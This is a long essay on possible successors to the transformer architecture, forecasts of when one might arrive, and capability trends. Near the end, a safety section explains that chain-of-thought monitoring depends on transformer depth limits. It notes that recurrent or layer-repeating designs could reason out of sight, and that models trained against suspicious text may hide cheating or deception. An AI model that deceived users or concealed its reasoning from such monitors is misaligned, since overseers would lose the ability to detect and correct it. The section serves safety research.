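A mixture-of-experts model replaces the small network after each attention step of an ordinary transformer with many such networks, called experts, and a learned router that sends each token to a few of them. *Kimi K3* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters and 896 experts for the router to choose from. The router picks only 16 for each token, so 104 billion parameters, fewer than 4% of the total, are active at once. Developers can therefore make a model much larger without a similar rise in the computation per token.

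This design leaves the attention layers unchanged, so it fails the attention test. It may pass the scaling test, if Forethought is right that its gains grow with compute. Most of the leading open models now use it, but it replaced an older kind of transformer, which uses every parameter for every token.

### Sparse attention

The quadratic growth of attention's arithmetic matters mainly for long inputs. In an ordinary transformer that represents each token with 7,168 numbers, as Kimi K3 does, comparing the token at position 2,000 with all the earlier ones and averaging their values takes about 7% as much arithmetic as the small network that follows. At position 1,000,000, it takes about 35 times as much. The model also has to store keys and values for every earlier token, and this cache can fill a processor's memory.

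Sparse attention reduces computation and memory traffic by having each token attend to only some of the earlier tokens. It changes the attention layers, whereas mixture-of-experts changes the networks between them. ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs* notes that developers can combine the two.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an open model that does so with two types of attention layer. The first type merges the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries. An indexer, which takes little compute, scores these entries and picks the most relevant, and the model attends to those and to a small window of recent tokens. The second type merges many more tokens into each entry and attends to every entry. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), which tested the smaller version of the model, counts 21 layers that select up to 512 entries and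 20 that read a cache compressed 128 to 1, which reduces a million tokens to about 7,800 entries.

DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens the larger version needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much cache. V3.2 already used sparse attention, so the saving over ordinary attention should be bigger. But at ten million tokens the compressed cache would have 78,000 entries, and the indexer would have to score ten times as many candidates as at a million. In the long run, total computation still grows with the square of the text's length, though from a much lower starting point. On a strict reading, the design therefore fails the scaling test, and DeepSeek's own report says the models "retain the Transformer".

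### Linear attention and state-space models

Another approach removes the growing cache altogether. Ordinary attention needs a separate score for every earlier token because softmax turns all the scores into weights together. If a designer drops softmax and uses the raw scores, the sum can be rearranged:

$$\sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\,v_j = \Big(\sum_j v_j k_j^T\Big)\,q = S\,q$$

The table $S$ has a fixed size. Each new token adds its own $v_j k_j^T$ to it, and the model can then forget that token's key and value. In the earlier example, where a model updates "bank" in "the river bank", the three words produce

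$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 2 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying $S$ by the query for "bank", (2, 0, 1, 1), gives 20 for water and 4 for money. Dividing by the sum of the raw scores, which is 6, gives (3.33, 0.67), close to the (3.15, 0.49) that ordinary attention produced.

This is called linear attention because its computation grows in proportion to the text's length. But a fixed table has limited room. Here, "river" has its own column, but "the" and "bank" already share one, and in a long book thousands of tokens would share the same few columns. DeltaNet layers reduce the problem by checking what the table returns for a new token's key and then correcting it towards the new value, so that new information replaces old. Kimi Delta Attention, which Moonshot AI uses, also lets old content fade. It has a separate gate for each channel of the memory, whereas the version in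 Alibaba's Qwen models has a single gate (jianyuh, 2025, *LLM Architecture Evolution*).

State-space models lead to nearly the same place from control engineering. They keep a state $h_t$ and update it with each input $x_t$:

$$h_t = A\,h_{t-1} + B\,x_t$$

This resembles the LSTM's memory equation, but $A$ and $B$ don't depend on the previous state, so a computer can work out many positions at once during training. In Mamba, the best-known family, $A$ and $B$ depend on the current token, so what the model keeps can vary from token to token. If $A$ is a forgetting rate and $B\,x_t$ is the new token's $v_t k_t^T$, the equation is linear attention with forgetting. People usually call only linear attention a form of attention, although the mathematics of the two is almost identical.

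A language model made entirely of such layers passes the attention test if linear attention doesn't count as attention. It also passes the scaling test on length. So far it has clearly failed the displacement test.

### Hybrids

Hybrid models have spread. Most of their layers are recurrent or linear, and a minority use full attention to look up exact details. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of ordinary attention with a compressed cache. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a collection of data sheets on open models, describes an NVIDIA model built on Nemotron 3 Super that has 40 Mamba layers and eight attention layers.

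Hybrids fail the attention test and, strictly speaking, the scaling test on length too. If a quarter of the layers use full attention, the computation that grows with the square of the length is a quarter as large, but it still grows that way.

It's harder to tell whether hybrids learn more from the same training compute. Moonshot AI claims that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, Kimi K2. That figure combines the effects of new attention layers, new connections between layers, a new mixture-of-experts design, and better data and training, so the hybrid attention might account for most of the gain or almost none. In jianyuh's table, the smaller Kimi Linear (48 billion parameters) only matches the performance of full attention. That would still be worthwhile, since it takes fewer computing resources to run on long texts.

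MiniMax tried linear attention but returned to full attention with its M2 model, according to jianyuh. Raschka's gallery lists a MiniMax model from October 2026 with sparse attention in all 60 layers, so the company eventually found another way to reduce the computation attention requires.

The saving in memory doesn't depend on giving up attention either. Raschka estimates that the cache grows by 8 KiB per token in the NVIDIA hybrid and by 27 KiB in Kimi K3, compared with 93 KiB in Tencent's Hy4, which uses sparse attention throughout. But the base model of ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which uses heavily compressed attention in every layer, needs only 8.5 KiB per token for the part of its cache that grows with the whole text. At a million tokens, that part and the NVIDIA hybrid's cache would each take up roughly 8 GiB. Attention itself keeps getting more efficient, which weakens the case that developers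 will have to abandon it because of the resources it uses.

### Text diffusion and reasoning training

Most language models write one token after another. A text diffusion model starts with a passage of blanks or random tokens and improves all of it over several steps. Developers typically train one by hiding a random share of the tokens in real text and having the network restore them.

Suppose a diffusion model writes 1,000 tokens in 50 passes. An ordinary model needs 1,000 steps, one for each token. The diffusion model works on all 1,000 positions in every pass, so it may well do more arithmetic, but it can finish sooner because a processor can handle those positions together, as it already does when training a transformer.

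The network that fills in the blanks is commonly a transformer. In that case, the training objective and the way of generating text are different, but the layers are the same. By the definitions used here, most of the novelty is in the training recipe, so a diffusion model could displace today's systems without replacing the transformer.

Reasoning training is an even clearer case. *DeepSeek-R1* reported large gains on contest mathematics with no change in architecture. For V4, after the architecture was fixed, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all. Reasoning models have displaced earlier ones at the top of most benchmarks, so a displacement test based only on which systems lead would wrongly count them as a new architecture.

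But reasoning training does affect which architectures are worth building. The V4 report cites long chains of reasoning, along with tasks that involve many documents or steps, as the reason to reduce the computation that attention requires. This reduction was less useful when models wrote short answers.

| Design | Lacks attention? | Scales differently? | Has displaced transformers among leading open models? |
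|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | No | Possibly, with training compute | No, it is a kind of transformer |
| Sparse attention, as in DeepSeek-V4 | No | Far cheaper on long texts, but still quadratic | No, it is a kind of transformer |
| State-space model without attention | Yes | Yes, with text length | No |
| Hybrid model | No | Cheaper on long texts, but still quadratic | In part |
| Text diffusion | Usually not | Not established | No |
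| Reasoning training | No | Architecture unchanged | No, it changes how developers train transformers |

### What leading models use in 2026

When Kimi K3 was released in July 2026, it was good evidence that a hybrid can compete near the top. Moonshot AI reported that it trailed only the strongest closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside testing firm, Artificial Analysis, got a broadly similar result, scoring it at 57.1 and ranking it fourth of 580 models, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The next-best open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1.

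In September Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro had narrowly overtaken K3 on a later version of the same index. Raschka's data sheet for a trillion-parameter Xiaomi model from that month lists 70 layers, all with attention, though in 60 of them the attention covers only nearby tokens. The best open hybrid and the best open model with attention in every layer therefore score so closely that the choice between the two designs doesn't seem to determine the ranking.

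Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts how often each design occurs across 101 models in the gallery. Fifteen combine attention with DeltaNet or similar linear layers, and seven use Mamba or related recurrent layers. One of those seven, xLSTM 7B, a descendant of the LSTM, is the only model in the count with no attention. That leaves 21 hybrids of these kinds, about a fifth of the total. The gallery is one person's selection and lists some families many times, so this fraction isn't a market share. It also includes old models such as GPT-2, which probably makes hybrids look rarer than they are among new releases.

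The newest designs in the gallery take different approaches. A model derived from K3 keeps K3's 69 linear layers and converts the remaining 24 to sparse attention. GLM-5.4, dated November 2026, uses attention in every layer but runs its middle 28 layers twice, so each token passes through 78 distinct layers in 106 steps. NVIDIA has published a 4-billion-parameter model that reuses layers in a similar way. Reusing layers is a form of recurrence over the depth of the network instead of the length of the text.

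Outsiders mostly can't tell what architecture the very best systems use, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the layers of their leading models. DeepSeek judged that its open model V4-Pro trailed the frontier by about three to six months in reasoning, so open models are a reasonable guide to what works at nearly the highest level. They are less reliable as evidence of what closed laboratories use, because those laboratories can copy anything in an open model and needn't reveal what they add. No leading system is known to have dropped attention, but a laboratory could have made that change without outsiders noticing.

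### The Frankle–Rush wager

In 2022, Jonathan Frankle publicly bet Sasha Rush that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the proposition.

Rush explained his side on the CS224U podcast that October. He was interested in S4, an early state-space model that did well on various tests. He had also prepared a talk on how transformers had changed in five years, and concluded that nothing important was different and that code from 2017 was still roughly right. He hoped that someone like Albert Gu, who worked on S4 in a lab with a fairly small budget, could invent something radically new, and he wanted to back that kind of exploration.

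Yet Rush already expected to lose the bet. Training a very large model takes years of planning, so the people in charge avoid risky changes. Hardware makers then design chips for transformers, which makes every alternative less attractive. He said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. On this view, the transformer could keep its position even if a better architecture existed.

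Frankle gave his reasons on another podcast, Gradient Dissent, in the episode *Jonathan Frankle*. He said that convolutional networks had lasted a very long time in vision, and that customers of his company, MosaicML, almost never requested the vision transformers that were supposed to replace them. He thought good inductive biases (useful assumptions built into a network's design) were relatively simple tricks that are hard to find. He also argued that attention was effective and used very little compute compared with the other parts of a large model, so it wasn't "asking to be replaced".

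The argument about compute has held up worst. It was right for texts of a few thousand tokens, as the 7% figure above suggests, but at a million tokens DeepSeek calls attention the dominant bottleneck. Developers responded mostly by compressing attention or using it in fewer layers. Frankle's prediction has therefore held up better than this argument for it. Rush's pessimism has also held up well, although the people running large projects were less conservative than he feared. Moonshot AI, for example, replaced most of the attention layers in a 2.8-trillion-parameter model with linear layers.

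### What "transformer-like" means

The wager's terms don't settle how to classify such a model. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, one trader asked whether mixture-of-experts models counted. Another said he had asked Rush, who basically said yes, as long as the experts are transformers. Someone else asked about Jamba, a hybrid of attention and Mamba, and was told it would count if the added components weren't breakthroughs. People could easily disagree about what qualifies as a breakthrough.

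On the podcast, Rush was just as unsure whether diffusion models would count. He described Imagen, Google's image generator, as mostly a text transformer with a diffusion model on top. He said he would have to ask Frankle about a diffusion model that consisted mainly of attention layers.

Other markets have stricter rules. In Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model qualifies as a transformer only if attention layers do most of the mixing of information between tokens, and linear attention counts as attention. The table applies this rule, a looser one and a stricter one to four open models.

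| Model | Layers with ordinary or sparse attention | Transformer if it has any attention | Transformer if mostly attention, including linear | Transformer if mostly ordinary or sparse attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | All | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | 24 of 93 | Yes | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron hybrid | 8 of 48 | Yes | No | No |
| xLSTM 7B | None | No | No | No |

(The 48 leaves out the NVIDIA model's expert layers, which don't pass information between tokens.) The rule that separates Kimi K3 from the NVIDIA hybrid depends largely on the names of their layers, since Mamba and linear attention have nearly the same equation. Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* stood at 28% in May 2026. It would count a diffusion language model as a new architecture if the model was also significantly better than earlier ones, but it wouldn't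 count something like mixture-of-experts. A forecaster with one consistent view of the technology could still give these markets very different probabilities.

### The odds on the wager

The two main forecasting sites have given different odds on the wager itself. Manifold put the chance that the transformer keeps its lead at 56% in August 2025 and 64% by April 2026, with 129 traders. Metaculus's similarly worded question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks*, stood at 90% in February 2025 and 98% by November, though with only 19 forecasters. If the transformer keeps its lead, the surprise will be 0.64 bits by Manifold's latest figure and 0.03 bits by Metaculus's. If it doesn't, the surprise will be 1.5 and 5.6 bits, respectively.

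Doubts about the wording probably explain some of the caution among Manifold traders, but the Metaculus question, which asked about "transformer models", was about as open to dispute. A play-money market with few traders can also stay at an odd price for a long time, because traders earn very little by correcting it. One trader who had bet on "no" sold his shares because he expected researchers to work on reinforcement learning and largely abandon the search for new architectures.

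In late 2026 the bet was still open, and Metaculus had scheduled its own question to resolve on 2 January 2027. The known designs favour Frankle, because every leading open model contains attention. Rush would win only if a hybrid led most benchmarks and the definition of a transformer was strict enough to exclude it, or if a closed model with an undisclosed design turned out to use something other than attention. Closed models lead most of those benchmarks, so the two men may have to settle the bet without knowing how the winning models work.

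### Rival programmes

Some groups want a larger break. Yann LeCun, who trained early convolutional networks at Bell Labs, has long argued that predicting the next word won't lead to human-level intelligence. After leaving Meta, he founded AMI Labs to pursue his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An ordinary video model might predict every pixel of the next frame, including the exact movement of leaves in the wind. A JEPA model predicts only a more abstract list of numbers computed from that frame, so it can leave out unpredictable details.

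JEPA changes what the model learns to predict more than it changes the layers. Meta's JEPA models for images and video used vision transformers to produce the abstract lists, so they fail the attention test despite the word "architecture" in the name. V-JEPA 2, from 2025, had about a billion parameters, and Meta's researchers reported its main results on understanding video and controlling robot arms. Meta released the model, so others can test it. But those results are weak evidence of whether the approach would beat transformers at language, which is what the wager is about.

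Pathway, a start-up, stores a model's short-term memory in the connections between simulated neurons, a scheme related to linear attention. Its BDH-CQ model has 150 million parameters and scores about 30% on ARC-AGI-1, the original collection of visual puzzles, where leading systems pass 97%. Kimi K3 activates almost 700 times as many parameters for each token, so this comparison doesn't show whether the design is good or bad. To isolate the architecture's contribution, independent researchers would have to train a transformer of the same size on the same puzzles and repeat the comparison at several larger sizes.

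The start-up Subquadratic claims that its model's computation grows more slowly than the square of the text's length, without the usual loss of quality, but this is disputed. The goal is old, and Gwern has sorted the many proposed methods into a hierarchy that includes recurrence and compressed summaries of earlier text. It's fairly easy to speed up attention by discarding information, so a measurement of speed alone would prove little. Outsiders would need to run the model on very long texts and check that it can still find and combine details from any part of them.

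ASI-Arch automates the search for new designs. Its language models propose a variant of linear attention, write the code, train a small model and use the results to choose the next experiment. In 1,773 experiments, the system found 105 designs that its developers reported as improvements. The developers ran the tests themselves, on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

With so many attempts, some designs will appear to win by luck. If one worthless design in twenty beat the baseline by chance, 1,773 such designs would produce about 89 false winners. Retesting the winners at larger sizes helps remove these, but 1.3 billion parameters is about an eightieth of what Kimi K3 uses for a single token, and a design's advantage can grow or vanish between those sizes. The search also covered only linear attention, a family people had already invented, so even a complete success would more likely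 have produced better layers for hybrids than an architecture nobody had thought of.

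## What past changes of method allow one to predict

None of these rival programmes has yet proved able to beat the transformer, so a forecaster has to rely on more general arguments, mostly from earlier changes of method. Asking what comes after the transformer combines four questions: whether a successor will come, when it will come, which design it will be, and what AI systems will then be able to do.

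Answering one of these questions well may not help with the others. Shannon was right in 1963 that neural networks had a long-range future, but he couldn't have said what they would do in 2012. Steinhardt's second set of benchmark forecasts accurately predicted what language models would be able to do in 2023, and he didn't need a view about their layers to make those forecasts.

### Every earlier method gave way

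The simplest argument has two premises:

1. Every dominant method before the transformer lost its place to another.
2. The transformer is a dominant method like the others.

It concludes that something will replace the transformer too.

Every method that dominated AI before the transformer lost its place, but this would be true whether or not the transformer is ever replaced. If an earlier method had kept its place, the transformer wouldn't be dominant now. Even if AI one day settles on a permanent method, every dominant method before it will have lost its place, so we can't use that history to determine whether the changes are over. Other parts of computing have settled, as business databases did on the relational design.

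The conclusion also has no date. It is consistent with the transformer lasting until 2028 or until 2090. A useful prediction would include a deadline, and setting one requires an estimate of the rate at which methods are replaced.

### From a count to a probability

Suppose changes happen at random and independently, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year. The chance of no change in the next $h$ years is then $e^{-\lambda h}$. Nobody knows $\lambda$, but a record of $k$ changes in $T$ years supports each value of $\lambda$ in proportion to $\lambda^k e^{-\lambda T}$.

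The calculation also needs a weight for each possible rate before anyone looks at the record. Statisticians often use $\lambda^{-1/2}$, known as the Jeffreys prior. In effect it adds half a change to the count, so a record without any changes doesn't imply that change is impossible. Averaging the chance of no change over all rates gives

$$P(\text{no change}) = \frac{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{k-1/2}\,e^{-\lambda (T+h)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty \lambda^{k-1/2}\,e^{-\lambda T}\,d\lambda} = \left(\frac{T}{T+h}\right)^{k+1/2}$$

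(Substituting $u = \lambda(T+h)$ in the upper integral and $u = \lambda T$ in the lower one leaves the same integral in both, and it cancels.) The chance of at least one change within $h$ years is therefore

$$1 - \left(\frac{T}{T+h}\right)^{k+1/2}$$

The table applies this to three periods. It counts only changes of the dominant architecture, so it excludes the switch to large-scale reinforcement learning in 2024.

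| Period | Changes counted | Chance of another within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2026 | 2 in 30 years (deep networks in 2012, transformers in 2017) | 32% | 51% |
| 2012–2026 | 2 in 14 years (the same two) | 53% | 74% |
| 2018–2026 | 0 in 8 years | 22% | 33% |

All three rows describe the same history, and they differ only in where the count begins.

The 53% is too high because its period starts with a change and counts it, but leaves out the years without a change before it. If many people looked back to the second most recent change and divided two by the years since then, their estimates would average twice the true rate. The 22% is too low because its period starts just after the latest change, and anyone who starts counting there will find no changes, whatever the true rate is. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 adds one year and one change, which raises the estimate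 to 48%.

It's safer to start at a date chosen for some other reason, and the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 is an obvious one. Four changes of architecture in the 70 years since then give a 27% chance of at least one more in the next five years. Counting the 2024 change of recipe as well gives 32%. But the older changes come from a small field that wrote rules by hand, and it isn't clear how much they help predict changes at companies that train neural networks.

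The starting weights matter too. If every rate gets equal weight beforehand, the 32% becomes 37% and the 22% becomes 38%. With so few changes to count, the answer depends heavily on assumptions that can't be tested against the record.

The rate may also change. The website Globaia reports that METR estimated, in an assessment of 5 November 2026, that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. If the whole field did research twice as fast, it would do ten years' worth of research at the old pace in the next five years, and the 32% would become 51%. But the faster research could go mostly into improving transformers, which would make them harder to replace.

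A reasonable starting estimate is about a 30% chance, within five years, of a change as large as those of 2012 and 2017. The estimate should be much higher if a hybrid model counts as a successor.

### Popper's argument

The formula says nothing about which design will win. The philosopher Karl Popper had an argument, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that seems to put that question out of reach altogether. His target was "historicism", the belief that history follows laws or patterns that let us predict its course. In brief:

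1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how our knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Someone who had predicted the transformer in 2010, in enough detail to build one, would have invented it then. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, illustrates the conclusion with Thomas Malthus, who forecast mass starvation by extending the trends of his day. Malthus couldn't have known what people would later learn about growing food.

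But the second step only rules out predicting the content of a discovery, not its likelihood or its effects. A drug company can't name the molecules it will find in the next ten years, but it can use its past record to estimate how many will reach the market. Likewise, someone in 2015 could have predicted that a good way to process all the words of a text at once would speed up training on graphics processors, without knowing how to do it.

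Popper immediately added, as McDonough explains, that his argument doesn't refute every kind of social prediction. He gave the example of economic theories about what will happen under certain conditions. A similar conditional prediction about AI is that if developers want models to read much longer texts, they will put more effort into cutting the computation that attention needs. The claim that the age of the transformer must give way to the age of the world model is closer to what Popper was attacking.

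Popper's argument also only partly applies to the choice of design, because new dominant methods have usually been in print for some time. Werbos had described backpropagation 12 years before it became well known, and attention was three years old when the transformer came out. If the next dominant method is already in a published paper, a forecaster has to pick it out from many others, which is difficult but not logically impossible. The argument applies in full only if nobody has thought of that method yet.

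Forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. McDonough notes that Marx's account of capitalism's weaknesses gave capitalists a chance to fix them. A forecast that transformers will last could instead help make itself true, by leading companies that believe it to design their chips for transformers.

### Hardware and sunk investment

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades because they need huge numbers of multiplications, which ordinary processors mostly did one after another. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team reported doing the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics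 processors.

Current hardware favors neural networks. According to the blog Computer Architecture Today, modern chips are designed mainly for commercial uses of deep networks and are exceptionally good at multiplying matrices. Developing a new chip takes two or three years and tens of millions of dollars, and the maker recovers that money only if people still want to run the same kind of program several years later. So chip makers build for methods that already dominate. An AI architecture that needs other operations runs slowly on these chips, so hardly anyone tests it at scale, and nobody gets the evidence that would justify building a chip for it.

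Capsule networks seem to have been held back by hardware. They were meant to make image recognition cope better with rotated objects, and they ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on graphics processors. They may also just have been a worse idea. It's hard to tell the two explanations apart, because nobody can test how capsule networks would have fared if researchers had had different chips.

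The case for lock-in often adds that companies have invested too much in transformers to change. Money already spent is a poor reason to keep a method, though, since a company saves by switching whenever the new method will cost less from now on. Suppose a new design needs $g$ times less arithmetic, but existing chips run it at only a fraction $e$ of their usual efficiency. It is cheaper to run if

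$$g \times e > 1$$

If a new design needs a third of the arithmetic ($g = 3$) but runs at half the efficiency, the running cost falls by a third. At a quarter of the efficiency, it rises by a third. A design that fits the hardware poorly therefore has to save enough arithmetic to make up for the lost efficiency. Switching also brings the one-off cost of rewriting software and retraining models, which is easier to recover the more a company spends on computing. Saving a third of $3 million a year might not cover that cost, but saving a third of $3 billion almost certainly would.

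Symbolic AI had its own hardware too, Lisp machines, but they didn't protect it in the 1980s. Moonshot AI replaced most of Kimi K3's attention layers with linear attention, even though the whole industry had optimised its software for standard attention. This was possible partly because linear attention also consists largely of matrix multiplications.

Lock-in is therefore more useful for predicting which design will come next than whether one will. A successor made of operations that current chips do well has a large head start over one that needs new chips. Even this isn't certain, because AI researchers don't control which hardware gets cheap. For example, video gamers paid for the development of the kind of chips used to train AlexNet.

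### Forecasting what systems will do

The fourth question may be easier because it doesn't require knowing the design. Muehlhauser suggests that, over long periods, capabilities are probably easier to forecast than the technical solutions behind them, since people have stronger incentives to get a capability than to achieve it in any particular way. For example, it's easier to predict how much computation a dollar will buy in twenty years than what kind of computer will perform it.

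The argument assumes that customers pay for results and mostly don't care how a system produces them. It also assumes that when one method stops improving, researchers can move to another that does the same job. If both are true, capabilities can rise steadily even as researchers replace the methods behind them.

The second assumption sometimes fails. After 1966, for example, no other method of machine translation was ready to take over, and the field stalled. A reliable trend can also measure the wrong thing. Muehlhauser gives little weight to the most common extrapolation of his day, which estimated how much computation the brain does and then when a computer that powerful would be affordable. The dates he quotes run from about 2019 to 2087. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the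 bottleneck. Even so, he cites a large review of past technology forecasts suggesting that extrapolating measured trends usually works better than asking experts.

### A test on Epoch AI's index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes it possible to check whether a general trend survives a change of method. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale, which lets it compare models that are too far apart for any single test. Its curves connect a model's capability $C$ to its expected score on a benchmark of difficulty $D$ roughly like this:

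$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here $a$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With made-up values of $D = 150$ and $a = 0.2$, a model at 140 scores 12%, one at 150 scores 50% and one at 160 scores 88%. As the index rises evenly, scores on one benchmark therefore rise slowly, then quickly, then level off. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which introduced the method, uses no information about time or compute, so a smooth trend over the years isn't built into the scale.

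Epoch AI found that the best scores of models from December 2021 to December 2025 fit two straight lines better than one. In the two-line fit, progress sped up from about 8 points a year to 15 in April 2024. The 90% intervals are wide, running from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break and from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up.

A later analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to 1 September 2026, fits one line to reasoning models, which rises 14 points a year, and another to the rest, which rises 6. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line began almost 5 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 points in June 2026. The line for non-reasoning models, if extended, would reach that level in the spring of 2029, nearly three years later.

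A capability forecast based on the old trend would have failed badly, even though it didn't depend on any guess about architecture. The break in the trend seems to have come from a change in the training recipe.

The new method also didn't improve everything equally. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that progress sped up on three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. In WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. The method therefore affects which results improve, even if the people paying for those results don't care how they are produced.

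A change of architecture in 2026 had much less visible effect. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.0 in April, and its successor K3, with mostly linear attention, scored 157.3 in July. Over roughly the same months, DeepSeek's V4-Pro rose from 149.2 to 155.2, presumably with the same layers throughout. Both companies gained about six points. The comparison is rough, because K3 also differed from K2.6 in size and training, and each score is uncertain by two or three points. But it shows no sign that the hybrid design changed Moonshot AI's trend.

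The index's data begin too late to show what happened in 2012 or 2017. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. Growth that fast may be enough to keep a trend straight through several inventions.

A more basic objection to reading speeds off the index is that modelling assumptions fix the size of its steps, so "twice as fast" is true only on that scale. *General capability*, a forum post about measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The choice of statistical model also affects the error margins, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a switch to a Bayesian version on 4 November 2026. An AI model that moves ahead of its rivals is still ahead on any reasonable scale, though, and the length of tasks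 that METR measures, in hours, also began to grow faster in 2024.

If the line for reasoning models continues, a model that sets a new record on 1 January 2027 should score about 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. The forecast is the same whether or not the model is a transformer. The interval doesn't allow for another break like the one in 2024, which a new method could cause.

### The bitter lesson

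A forecaster can predict what kind of method will win without naming the next design. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The amount of computation available hardly changes within a single project, so researchers get better results by building in what they know about the problem. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a longer period, methods that can use more of it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge. In his notes on the essay, Nielsen singles out search and learning as the methods that can use more computation.

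Much of the history fits this pattern, including Deep Blue's search, statistical speech recognition and the transformer. XCON, by contrast, depended on the labour of specialists, which didn't get cheaper.

The lesson is more useful for ruling methods out than for choosing among the rest. In 1990 it would have been a good reason to bet against hand-written rules, but not to choose neural networks over genetic algorithms. Today it doesn't rule out hybrids, text diffusion, JEPA or larger transformers. People can even draw opposite conclusions from it about language models, which use enormous amounts of computation but learn from text that people wrote. Someone who stresses the computation will expect them to keep winning, while someone who stresses the text may expect them to lose to systems that learn from their own experience.

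"The Bitter Lesson" predicts that general methods that make use of computation will "ultimately" be the most effective, but it doesn't predict when. Hand-designed features held the records in image recognition for more than twenty years after LeCun began training convolutional networks. A company that had bet on general methods in 1990 might well have gone bankrupt before the prediction came true.

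### What depends on the architecture in safety work

The choice of design matters for AI safety because some safety methods suit only certain kinds of system. In one such method, a person or another program reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, looking for signs that the model is planning to cheat on a test or deceive its users.

This works partly because of how a transformer computes. For each token, the model runs through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers below it. The model can carry an unfinished calculation back to the bottom layer only by writing something down. If the layers allow 100 steps in a row, a calculation of 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, needs at least ten tokens. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through the text, where people have a chance to read it.

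Other designs would weaken this. A model that runs its layers ten times could do the same 1,000 steps without writing a word in between. GLM-5.4 already repeats some of its layers, though only once. An LSTM could also carry unfinished work forward in its state. Linear attention makes less difference because its memory updates are simple enough to compute in parallel, so they add few sequential steps. How much reasoning a design can do out of sight matters more here than whether it passes the attention test.

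Even with a transformer, the text a model writes is an imperfect guide to its reasoning. The model can do some short reasoning without writing it down, and training that punishes suspicious text may teach it to write harmless text while behaving just as badly.

Other safety methods depend on the design to varying degrees. Tools that trace which words a model attends to need attention layers. Restricting what a system can access, or checking its actions, should work on almost any design. Testing before release is somewhere in between, because it depends on people using the same model that passed the test. That is roughly true of today's language models, whose parameters stay fixed after training. A system that kept learning from its users would need to be tested repeatedly.

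Some researchers expect a system that learns from experience and doesn't need much of it. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes this as the ambition behind several start-ups. A learner driver in Florida logs 50 supervised hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. LeCun's programme combines a model of how the world works with learning by trial and error.

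Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the brain, expects human-level AI to come from a design of roughly this type, one that learns continuously, builds a model of the world and plans to get whatever its reward system favours. He concludes that many safety methods for language models won't carry over, and that researchers should work out now what kind of reward would make such a system care about people. He therefore studies how the human brain produces social instincts. He also thinks the design may need much less compute than language models do, in which case it could become very capable soon after someone gets it to work, with little warning from benchmark trends.

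The brain is good evidence that such a design is possible, but no evidence that researchers will find it soon. Transformer notes that scaling still works well, that little hard evidence suggests it will stop soon, and that language models might reach general intelligence before any alternative is ready. If that happens, people will still be able to read some of the reasoning of the first dangerous systems, and work on today's models will have been the right preparation.

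The rate calculation gives some idea of how to divide research effort. With two changes in 30 years, a safety method that takes three years to develop has about a 79% chance of being ready before the dominant architecture changes again. Those odds are good enough for most researchers to work on existing systems. But there is about a one-in-five chance that a method that depends on the transformer will arrive too late, so it makes sense for some people to work on the problem Byrnes describes, even if they think he is probably wrong about what comes next.

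## Whether the present boom could end in another winter

Any estimate of how soon the next architecture will come assumes that AI research continues at about its present pace. A collapse in funding would undermine that assumption, and there is a simple argument for expecting one. In the past, great enthusiasm for AI was followed by disappointing results and a loss of funding. Enthusiasm is greater now than ever, so another collapse should follow.

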